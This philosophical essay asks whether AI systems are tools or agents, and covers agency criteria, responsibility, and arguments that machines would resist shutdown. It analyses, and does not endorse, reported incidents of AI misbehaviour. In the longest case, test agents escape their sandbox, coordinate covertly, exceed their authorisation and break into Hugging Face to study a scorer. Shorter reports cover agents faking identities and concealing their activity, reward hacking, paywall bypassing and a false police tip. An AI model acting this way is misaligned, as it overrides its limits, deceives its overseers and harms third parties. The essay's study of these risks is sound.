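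Babies are the one case in which treating something as an agent does seem to help make it one. Gell remarks that the Egyptian priests cared for their gods in much the same way as we bring out agency in children. Parents answer a baby's babbling as though it meant something, and this helps the baby eventually learn to mean things. It works because the baby's brain changes in response to what it hears and sees. A doll doesn't change in this way, so it learns nothing even if a child talks to it patiently for years.

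## What makes a system an agent, and what use can add

The office's mail program falls between the baby and the doll. The staff have set it up to act without them, and it now stores notes about the people it writes to. Whether this makes it an agent depends on what an agent is, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

### Four sets of criteria

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed three conditions that don't mention minds at all:

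- interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A system meets these conditions only at a given level of abstraction, which is roughly the set of features someone chooses to observe. For example, around 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator drew a bead at random to choose the move, added beads after a win and removed some after a loss, so the machine gradually played better. An opponent who sees only the moves will think the machine has changed how it plays, while someone who also watches the operator will see a rule about beads that never changes. The machine is therefore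 adaptable at the opponent's level but not at the operator's.

Floridi and Sanders also call such a system a moral agent if its actions can be good or evil, even when it has no mental states and bears no responsibility. This is much weaker than moral agency in the usual sense. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that a program running on a table of rules it can't modify may look like a person to its user but not to its designer, so the program isn't a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for it. The objection seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle which level of description to use for other kinds of agency, because a person's brain also follows fixed laws when described in enough detail.

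*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents causally, as systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. This is very close to goal-directed agency. A thermostat fails the test because it would keep the same policy if its heater were rewired so that its signals had a different effect.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, divide this definition into three abilities, which come in degrees: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions relate to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. They rate a language model well below a person. The model has learned which responses tend to go with which prompts, and it adjusts to the conversation, but a person can also imagine what would have happened if she had acted differently,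 and rethink her whole approach. Miehling and colleagues stress that these abilities concern autonomy over means, in which the system finds its own way to a goal that somebody else may have set.

Kenton's definition also leaves open how much to include in the system. If heaters cooled rooms, engineers would have wired thermostats the other way round. So a system that includes both the thermostat and its engineers would adapt, but the thermostat alone wouldn't.

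Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, don't try to draw a single line between agents and other things. They rate a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions:

- Autonomy is the ability to act without external direction. At 0 a system can act only as its user dictates, and at 5 it performs every task without oversight.
- Efficacy combines how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Acting in a simulation counts for least, acting through people for more, and acting directly on the physical world for most.
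- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into smaller ones, to generating goals of its own.
- Generality runs from no task at all to everything that people can do with their minds.

The resulting profiles can be uneven. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy and 1 for generality, because it can affect only a game of Go. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy.

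These three approaches all apply easily to machines. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set a much higher standard. They begin with the thought that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm, and they turn this into three conditions:

- individuality: the system defines its own identity, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings;
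- interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment;
- normativity: it regulates this activity according to norms of its own.

A kitten has to stay warm to live, so warmth is good by the kitten's own norm. But when its mother warms it by lying down beside it, she is the one acting. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts in the patient's body but serves no norm of the patient's. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from the water, it needs sugar to survive, and it controls its own swimming.

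Asymmetry is hard to define because a body and its surroundings always affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment. Each changes depending on both, so dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E). F and G also depend on background conditions, some of which, labelled p, the system can alter. At certain times it alters them by Δp = H(S), which depends on the system alone. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who slips fall in almost the same way, mostly because of gravity and air resistance. But the dive is an action because the diver's own muscles ended her contact with the ledge.

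According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, an agent needs a metabolism. The original paper is less strict and treats being alive as sufficient for agency but not necessary. Agency depends on a network of processes that keep one another going, and these could be habits or patterns of brain activity as well as chemical reactions.

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to define its own identity because otherwise somebody else must decide where the system ends, as we do when we call a desk, a lamp and a computer a workplace because it suits us. If every agent's identity depended on an observer, each observer would need another, in an endless regress. This is a good argument that some agents define themselves, but it doesn't show that all of them do, because the regress stops at one living observer, who can then point to a machine and ask whether it adapts.

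### One model, two settings

Suppose an office uses a language model to answer one question about how to reply to a complaint. The office then sets up the same model to run its mail for a week, with a goal, stored notes, access to the letters and the calendar, and permission to act on its own. The table compares these two uses with a hammer and a thermostat.

| Criteria | Hammer | Thermostat | Model answering one question | Same model running the mail |
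|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | None | Interactivity | Interactivity | All three in the system as a whole, though the weights never adapt |
| Would change its policy if its actions had different effects | No | No | Only if the question mentions the difference | Yes, because it can observe the effects and change course |
| Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality (each 0 to 5) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 3 |
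| Individuality, asymmetry, normativity | None | None | Hardly any asymmetry | More asymmetry, but still no individuality or normativity |

The numbers are only a guide. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not rate hammers or thermostats, and the language model's scores are those they gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Those are different models, so some of the difference in their scores comes from the models' weights. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that the same model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools. The thermostat gets a surprisingly high 3 for efficacy because it acts directly on a physical room. They admit that how they weight different environments may need adjusting, and it probably does, since the scale gives a thermostat more efficacy than a chatbot.

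By the criteria of Floridi and Sanders and of Kenton, the model answering one question is at most a borderline agent, while the system running the mail is clearly one. Both use the same weights, so the difference comes from the system's notes, tools and permissions, and from the loop that returns the result of each action to the model. The system can look for another address if a letter comes back undelivered, whereas the model answering one question gets no feedback on whether anyone sent its reply.

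Van de Poel's point about the leg applies here too, so the larger system can be an agent without the weights being one. But this system differs from Latour's man with a gun, in which nothing selects actions once the man is gone. The mail program still answers letters after the staff go home for the night, and it chooses which to deal with first.

Supplying a goal and a tool is part of what engineers mean by building an agent, and people can now do both while using a product. An office worker does so when she types "keep on top of the complaints" and ticks a box to allow access to the calendar. A defender of the tool view might say that the agency comes from engineering rather than use, because people built another machine out of the model. That distinction was clear when engineers built machines and customers used them, but it is less clear when users do part of the building.

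### Barandiaran and Almendros on language models

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity to the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and concludes that these models are not autonomous agents.

They argue that it isn't even clear what the individual would be. The text passing through the network changes at every step, the network is a fixed set of operations, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes. None of these produces or maintains itself. People keep them all running, and once the model finishes an answer, no trace of what it did remains in the weights.

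The model also has nothing at stake. Engineers chose the measure of error that shaped it, and a bad answer doesn't threaten its existence the way poison threatens a bacterium's. Barandiaran and Almendros see a sign of this in how models could often find mistakes in their own answers when asked, but didn't otherwise.

Asymmetry is less clear-cut. A prompt starts the model, which then moves passively towards an output. But each token it produces becomes part of the text it works from next, so it partly shapes the process that drives it. Barandiaran and Almendros think that adding memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other models increases this effect. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and so relies on notes and photographs to act. The comparison helps their opponents somewhat, since we don't think the man stops being an agent because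 he relies on notes to remember. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that he already had a life and purposes of his own for the notes to serve.

Barandiaran and Almendros offer an explanation for why talking to a chatbot feels like talking to somebody, even if it isn't an agent. They point out that people can hold an imaginary conversation with an absent friend by filling in the friend's side. A chatbot supplies the words, but the user still imagines a person who means them. Barandiaran and Almendros call this the "ghostly" component of the interaction. The user has a genuine experience of conversation with what they describe as a "library-that-talks". Unlike Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, they don't think social practice can settle what the system is, and say we have to look at how it works.

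Barandiaran and Almendros also identify a way of acting together that fits Latour's idea better than his example of the gun does. A writer begins a sentence and the software suggests the rest. She keeps the suggestion because it is what she was about to say, or what she now thinks she was about to say. It arrived while she was still forming her intention, and they call the result "midtended" agency. She can still delete the sentence, so the program hasn't replaced her judgement, but unlike a hammer, it suggests what to make.

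### Agents built since then

Some of their doubts in 2024 were practical. They wrote that a model's errors build up when no person is there to correct it, so a system that was 98% accurate at baking a cake could still end up putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Agents at that time did much worse than people on tests of long tasks.

This is no longer a good reason to deny that they are agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) mentions a security test in which a model created several fake identities to get malicious code approved, then disguised its earlier activity when challenged. Models since trained to reason at length also often catch their own mistakes partway through a task without being asked. These systems are agents by Kenton's definition.

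The argument about individuality and normativity is largely unaffected, because a program that corrects its own work is applying a standard that training gave it, and it still has nothing to lose. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) appears to disagree. It combines the criteria of Floridi and Sanders with those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and concludes that large models already show interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. But it drops individuality and counts a system as normative if goals guide its behaviour, whoever set them, so the disagreement is mostly about the criteria rather than what the models do.

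Suppose a company made an AI agent earn the money for its own servers and shut it down if it failed. The agent would have something at stake, at least in the sense that it would stop running if it did badly. It still wouldn't produce itself as a bacterium does, and somebody could restart it from a copy of the weights.

The office's mail program might be part of an agent, like a kidney, rather than an agent itself. The office depends on the program to keep its customers, and the program depends on the office for electricity. By the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, processes that keep one another going in this way belong to a single individual, which might be the office with the program inside it. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show that systems with people in them are autonomous agents.

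Even if we prefer the embodied criteria for agency, they are a poor guide to danger. A system without norms of its own can still get round obstacles to pursue a goal that somebody gave it carelessly. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves criticize people who think the risks of AI will fade once everyone sees that it is only statistics. They do suggest that one kind of danger requires full agency. A system that could create its own norms might revolt, so the lack of real autonomy may be a safety feature.

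### How use changes the system itself

In the examples so far, people built things around a model without changing its weights. Use can also change how a system behaves within a conversation, from one conversation to the next, and through further training.

Within a conversation, the model works from everything it and the user have written so far. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave chatbots instructions about how to behave and had them talk to each other. Within eight rounds, the chatbots had drifted significantly from their instructions. The researchers partly attributed this to attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next token. As the conversation grows, the opening instructions receive a smaller share of the attention.

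The subject of a conversation also affects how a model behaves. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues measured how far several models moved from their usual character as helpful assistants. The models stayed close to it in conversations about programming, but tended to move away in conversations that resembled therapy or in which users pressed them about their own nature.

Somebody who talks to a chatbot for hours may therefore be right that the conversation has changed it. But drift is weak evidence of growing agency, because a system that drifts from its instructions has usually become less reliable at pursuing a goal. The change also disappears when the user opens a new conversation, unless the software has stored something.

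Stored memory is more important for agency because it lets the effects of use build up. Suppose the mail program records that the landlord replies only on Mondays. The next time a pipe bursts on a Thursday, it telephones the plumber instead of writing to the landlord. The same event now leads to a different action, although no engineer has changed the system. This is adaptability in Floridi and Sanders's sense, at the level of the whole system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that memory lets an agent carry out long-term plans, which a model that forgets can hardly do. Memory also makes mistakes last longer. If the program wrongly records that the landlord has agreed to lower the rent, the error may affect every letter until somebody finds and deletes the note.

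Training on users' reactions goes further, because it changes the weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

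Before release, users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release test specifically for flattery, and it released the update. Afterwards it said that the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

Each user who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down was judging one answer, and the engineers were trying to make the model more helpful. This tendency came from the way the training combined a very large number of those judgements. It is a clear case of use changing a system in a way that neither its users nor its makers intended.

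Whether it made the model more of an agent again depends on where we draw the boundary. The finished model may simply have flattered people out of habit, as a thermostat switches on in the cold. But the model together with its training did adapt to its effects on people. If users had given a thumbs-up to blunt answers, training would have made the model blunter. The model and its training, taken as one system, come much closer to meeting Kenton's condition than the finished model does by itself.

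### Gwern Branwen on why tools become agents

If deployment can turn a model into an agent, one response is to avoid deploying it that way. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the best route and leaves the driving to a person. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. Despite the title, this argument doesn't depend on software wanting anything.

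Part of the reason is speed, since a system that needs a person to approve every action can work no faster than that person. A trading firm that lets its program buy and sell will act before one whose program only gives advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use almost the same pair of examples to show how efficacy differs, and the version with more efficacy also has more potential for harm.

Branwen also claims that agents will give better advice than tools. A system that has learned to choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard question, and when to look something up or run another program. Each of these choices can improve its answers, so even a customer who only wants a good answer would have a reason to prefer an agent. Branwen concludes that an arrangement where everybody uses only tools would be unstable, even if everybody agreed it was safer.

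This has held up well. Developers have since trained models to spend longer on harder problems, search the web and run code, largely because the answers are better. Companies have also been keen to sell agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that Salesforce, a business software company, aimed to deploy a billion of them by the end of 2025.

The argument is weaker as a claim about what must happen. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies could get very general abilities from many separate AI services, each doing a limited task, without building a single agent that pursues broad goals over long periods. A service can choose what to look up and still stop when it has produced its answer. Competition also doesn't always favour speed. Hospitals make doctors sign prescriptions, although this takes time, because a wrong dose can kill and the law requires a signature.

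Defenders of the tool view can fairly point out that people make all these decisions. Branwen would agree, since the argument is about people's incentives. But those incentives make "it only does what we let it do" less reassuring, because each firm decides what to allow with its rivals in mind. The office could insist on approving every letter before the program sends it, but it would have to keep doing so after its competitors had stopped. With forty drafts waiting every morning, the staff might soon be approving letters they hadn't read.

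## Whether all harm from technology is human misuse

The tool view includes the claim that all danger from technology comes from how people use it. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how broadly we define "misuse". The office staff who approve letters unread mean no harm. Suppose one of the letters wrongly tells a customer that her insurance has lapsed, and she puts off an operation because of it. The staff were careless, or perhaps only busy, but it would be odd to say that they had misused the program.

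### Four kinds of harm

Misuse, in the ordinary sense, is harm that a user intends or knowingly risks. A swindler who has a chatbot write begging letters to pensioners is misusing it. The tool view describes this kind of harm well, since the swindler wants the money and uses the chatbot much like a printing press.

An accident is unintended harm caused by something failing or behaving unexpectedly. Defenders of the tool view have to trace it to somebody who designed, tested or maintained the technology badly. There often is such a person, but not always. Manufacturers adopted the refrigerator gases that Feenberg discusses around 1930 because, unlike earlier ones, they weren't flammable or toxic. Scientists didn't work out that these gases threatened the ozone layer until 1974, so it is hard to say who should have known better in 1935.

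Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents misses structural harm, in which a technology can change people's situation so that choices reasonable for each of them add up to a bad result. For example, nuclear powers deter each other partly by hiding some of their missiles. If AI made hidden missiles much easier to find, each government might fear losing its own in a surprise attack, and so be quicker to fire them in a crisis. This danger would arise even if every sensor worked and every government used its sensors only for defence. People would still make every choice, as a defender of the tool view can point out, but telling each government to use its sensors responsibly wouldn't help much, because the problem lies in how their choices combine. Gwern Branwen's argument about firms that would lose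 out if they kept approving every action describes the same kind of problem.

A system can also cause harm in pursuing a goal. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and it closes them all without answering. The manager wanted happier customers, so this isn't misuse. It isn't quite a breakdown either, because a more reliable brake causes fewer accidents, but an agent that was better at reducing the number of open complaints might only close them faster. On the tool view, the harm must come from the manager describing the goal badly. That may be a fair judgement about blame, but it leaves out that the agent chose this method without anyone suggesting it.

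An event can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, the swindler might use an agent that goes much further than he asked.

### Stretching the word "misuse"

If every human decision that precedes a harm counts as use, then every harm from an artifact counts as misuse, whatever happens, because artifacts are by definition made by people. A defender of the tool view may define use this broadly, since all these examples involve human decisions. Chai and Railton's list of threats already includes design and training, and one could add testing, selling, and failing to pass a law. By this definition, even if a machine poisoned a city against the wishes of everyone who built it, that would be misuse, because they built it.

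No event could contradict the claim that all harm from technology is human misuse, so the claim can't reassure anybody about machines. It also puts a murderer, an engineer who skipped a test and a refrigerator maker in 1935 in the same category, although we would want to treat them very differently.

A more useful claim, between these two, is that whenever technology causes harm, someone was at fault, either for intending the harm or for failing to take reasonable care. This claim is worth arguing about because it could be false. The refrigerator gases suggest that it isn't always true, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that machines that learn would make it false much more often.

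### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, assumes that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave. Somebody usually has that control over an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what it will do, and an operator who ignores the manual takes on the responsibility. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. If it causes harm that nobody could foresee or prevent, there may be no one we can fairly blame.

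Today's AI agents fit this description fairly well, since the notes they store can change what they do next.

Matthias is right that nobody can predict every action of a learning machine. One reply is that people can be negligent without foreseeing exactly what will happen. A camper who leaves a fire burning in a dry wood is negligent, even without knowing which tree will catch first, because a reasonable person would have expected this kind of harm and taken precautions.

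Strict liability is another legal answer. It requires someone to pay for harm even if they took every care, and many legal systems apply it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. A zoo may owe money to a visitor bitten by its tiger, however good the fence was. This fills the gap for the victim and gives the zoo a reason to consider the risk before buying a tiger. But it doesn't show that anyone at the zoo deserves blame, which is what Matthias asked about.

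The most far-reaching reply to Matthias starts from his own premise that companies can't predict what some machines will do. A company can at least know this about its machine, and running it anyway is a choice fully within the company's control. Matthias considered the option of not using such machines but didn't think society would realistically take it. The duty needn't be to avoid them all, though. A lift that learns when people arrive for work can do little worse than keep them waiting, but an unpredictable program that can reach other people's computers needs much stronger precautions or shouldn't run at all.

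These replies don't cover every case, because someone may take every reasonable precaution and still encounter a kind of harm that no one had reason to expect. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the best-documented case so far is one that Ezra Klein raised with Jensen Huang.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident.

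The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release.

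Nobody seems to have intended the break-in. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended". The company has an interest in saying so, but METR also found that the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness. The Californian broadcaster KQED said that the models "were told to hack" but not "to leave the building". So this was not misuse in the sense of harm that a user wants.

Whether anybody could have foreseen it is more contested. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it also lists several warnings:

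- In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared software store, and some got onto the internet without permission. Around 26 May, a team at the company noticed activity of both kinds.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of ExploitGym, in which agents were again using the store to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
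- On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the store unavailable, and staff discovered that somebody or something had taken control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Agents had already left their test environment and worked together without permission, so even if perhaps no one could have predicted the target, the kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that with hindsight it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

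OpenAI's staff were therefore best placed to stop the agents, in late June or before the tests resumed. The company had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible reason, but testing without safeguards makes containment more important. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives to customers, it found that agents could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise computers they had no reason to access. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, during the attack. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents a week later.

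### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had a task that could not be done. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it, but they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. According to METR, OpenAI had never set up this check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

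METR used AI to sort through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60. Roughly another 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these figures carefully, and they warn that the AI often made mistakes. They also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

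The passages the investigators quote still make it unlikely that the agents simply misunderstood the limits of their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that it was going beyond what anyone had intended, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

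Training explains some of this. In an example from OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice website that offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. Rewards like this make similar behaviour more likely, and OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on. The people who created these rewards had meant to reward finishing the task.

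### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation, and alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had made public.

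In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls talk of "rogue" AI a science fiction fantasy and the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them without proper oversight, in a flawed environment that the models could exploit. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

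An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the state was singling the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a rather weak answer to the charge of negligence, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every laboratory knows about.

If Bonta can prove that the company knew what it was risking, the case comes close to misuse, since misuse includes harm that a user knowingly risks. OpenAI's account suggests a more ordinary failure, in which one team saw the messages in May, the staff on call saw them in June, and the leaders responsible for dealing with incidents didn't realise in July how much they mattered. It would be hard to pick out one employee who deserves most of the blame. But a court can find a company negligent without doing so, so the break-in is not a good example of Matthias's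 gap.

### Careless people and agents with goals

Someone who holds the tool view can therefore attribute the break-in to a company that ignored warnings and left gaps in its defences, while someone who thinks agency emerges from use can attribute it to agents that chose their own way to a goal. There is good evidence for both explanations.

The agents seem to have chosen their actions for their expected effects. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag, because they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that had seen it too early. One agent that assigned work to many others hoped to reach the computers running the test through Hugging Face's computers. It had others look for a connection and appeared to lose interest when they found none, though METR notes that it may have run out of time.

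The agents differ from floodwater, which a sceptic might compare them to because it also finds every gap in a dike. Water goes through a gap whether or not there is anything useful on the other side, and it can't be mistaken. Anyone who knew how OpenAI really scored the test would have expected the agents to hand in the flag and stop. To predict what they did, one has to suppose that they believed in a check that didn't exist. Dennett would count this as evidence that the agents had beliefs as well as goals. Searle would disagree, but he could still accept that they were working towards a result.

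None of this counts against the charge of carelessness. A farmer who leaves a gate open beside a field of sheep, when his dog is known to chase them, is careless because the dog has aims of its own. California Attorney General Bonta similarly argues that OpenAI needed better safeguards because it knew its models could act deceptively and destructively to complete their tasks. A spreadsheet program would not have gone through the same gaps in the safeguards.

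Other critics of the companies combine the two readings. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company, on behalf of 15 states, of a "complete lack of oversight", and describes the model as having gained access to other networks. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a suit that four campaign groups brought against five AI developers in November, goes further. It stresses that the agents acted without human control and gives this as a reason to hold the companies responsible. Here talk of AI agency is meant to place blame on companies, whereas Bryson and others fear that it helps them escape blame.

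The misuse claim treats who is responsible for a harm and where the danger came from as the same question. People may well be responsible for everything that happened at Hugging Face, but that doesn't mean the danger came only from what they did, because the same carelessness with a different kind of program would have done no harm. The distinction affects what a company should do next. OpenAI plans to isolate its tests better and watch them more closely, which addresses the carelessness. It also plans to change how it trains its models, which makes sense only if part of the problem was what they had learned to do.

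### The false tip in Philadelphia

Some incidents are weaker evidence of goal-directed agency. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs also lists incidents involving Anthropic's models. In one, Claude got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data. Claude found a way round an obstacle, as OpenAI's agents did, but on a smaller scale.

Another incident is harder to interpret. The complaint cites an ABC News report of October 2026, in which officials said that an Anthropic model had given the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A person who did this would probably have a reason to lie, but a program that fills in whatever form it comes across could send the same tip without pursuing any goal. The tip alone is therefore weak evidence of the model's goals. Better evidence would include what task the model was working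 on and whether it would still have sent the tip if doing so had not helped.

Even if the plaintiffs are right that no human was in control, there is still a case that somebody was careless, because somebody had let a program contact the police without anyone checking what it sent.

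## Whether a machine would have reason to prevent its shutdown

The last of the tool view's three claims is that people can always switch a machine off. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 radio talk that if machines came to think better than people, we might still keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the talk as an early warning about control. Turing's worry was partly about pride, since he thought we would "feel greatly humbled" even if we could keep machines subservient. He didn't discuss in the talk whether a machine would try to keep its power on. But in a Manchester lecture the same year, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in *If We Succeed* (2022), Turing said he expected machines to take control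 at some stage.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that machines can't originate anything and so must always remain open to human interference. His counterexample was a draughts program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games and, after ten to twenty hours of training, could beat the person who had written it. The example answers the claim about originality but not the one about interference, because the programmer could still have unplugged the machine during a game.

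Wiener's argument about speed is better. He argued that we might be able to stop a fast machine but "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the people in charge of such machines to a patient with ataxia, who has strong muscles but falls over because he can't feel where his legs are. The same problem can arise with slower machines. Wiener imagined a bottle factory run for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

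The bottle factory does nothing to stay on, and its owner could stop it with a telephone call if he knew that he should. So an off switch can fail to protect people even when the machine has no agency. Whether a machine might also resist being shut down is a separate question, and the best-known argument that it would came nearly fifty years later.

### Staying on as a means

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from the previous year, was a robot that plays chess. He warned that if it started behaving badly, people might think they could just unplug it, but it would try to stop them. The argument has four steps:

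1. The robot chooses whichever actions it predicts will best serve its goal.
2. It predicts that it will play less chess if somebody turns it off.
3. It can do something to make this less likely, at little cost to its chess.
4. So it does that.

Staying on is only a means to the machine's goal here, and the same steps work for almost any other goal. Russell's version is about a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. Omohundro called the tendency a "drive", but he meant only that it would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument requires goal-directed agency and some knowledge of the world, but no feelings. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* describes the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* where the computer says "I'm afraid, Dave" while an astronaut disconnects it, but a machine could go through all four steps without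 being afraid.

Even supporters of the argument sometimes blur this distinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said of chatbots that "They want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that, when asked whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he gave roughly Omohundro's argument, that a sufficiently intelligent agent will adopt survival as a subgoal. That differs from how people want to survive, since few of them stay alive in order to complete a task.

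Ordinary chess programs pursue a goal against opposition, but they don't guard their plugs because they consider only positions on a board. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an encyclopedia-style entry on Russell's phrase, states that a machine would prevent its shutdown only if it understood enough to connect being shut down with the coffee not arriving, and if nobody had taken other measures to prevent the behaviour. A machine that knew more about the world would therefore be more likely to make this connection, even if its goal stayed the same.

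In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says the logic is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. He also recalls audience members standing up, red in the face, to object.

### Zador and LeCun on instinct

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected in *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019) that people expect intelligent machines to seek survival and power because intelligence went together with both in our own ancestors. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through natural selection, so in their view it has no such instinct and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They added that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without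 clear hierarchies.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that cleverness by itself makes a creature power-hungry. It doesn't answer Omohundro, because he also starts with a machine that serves whatever goal people set, and he claims that the machine usually has to be on to do that. The elephant example doesn't help much either, since an elephant with no interest in ruling the others will still run from a lion.

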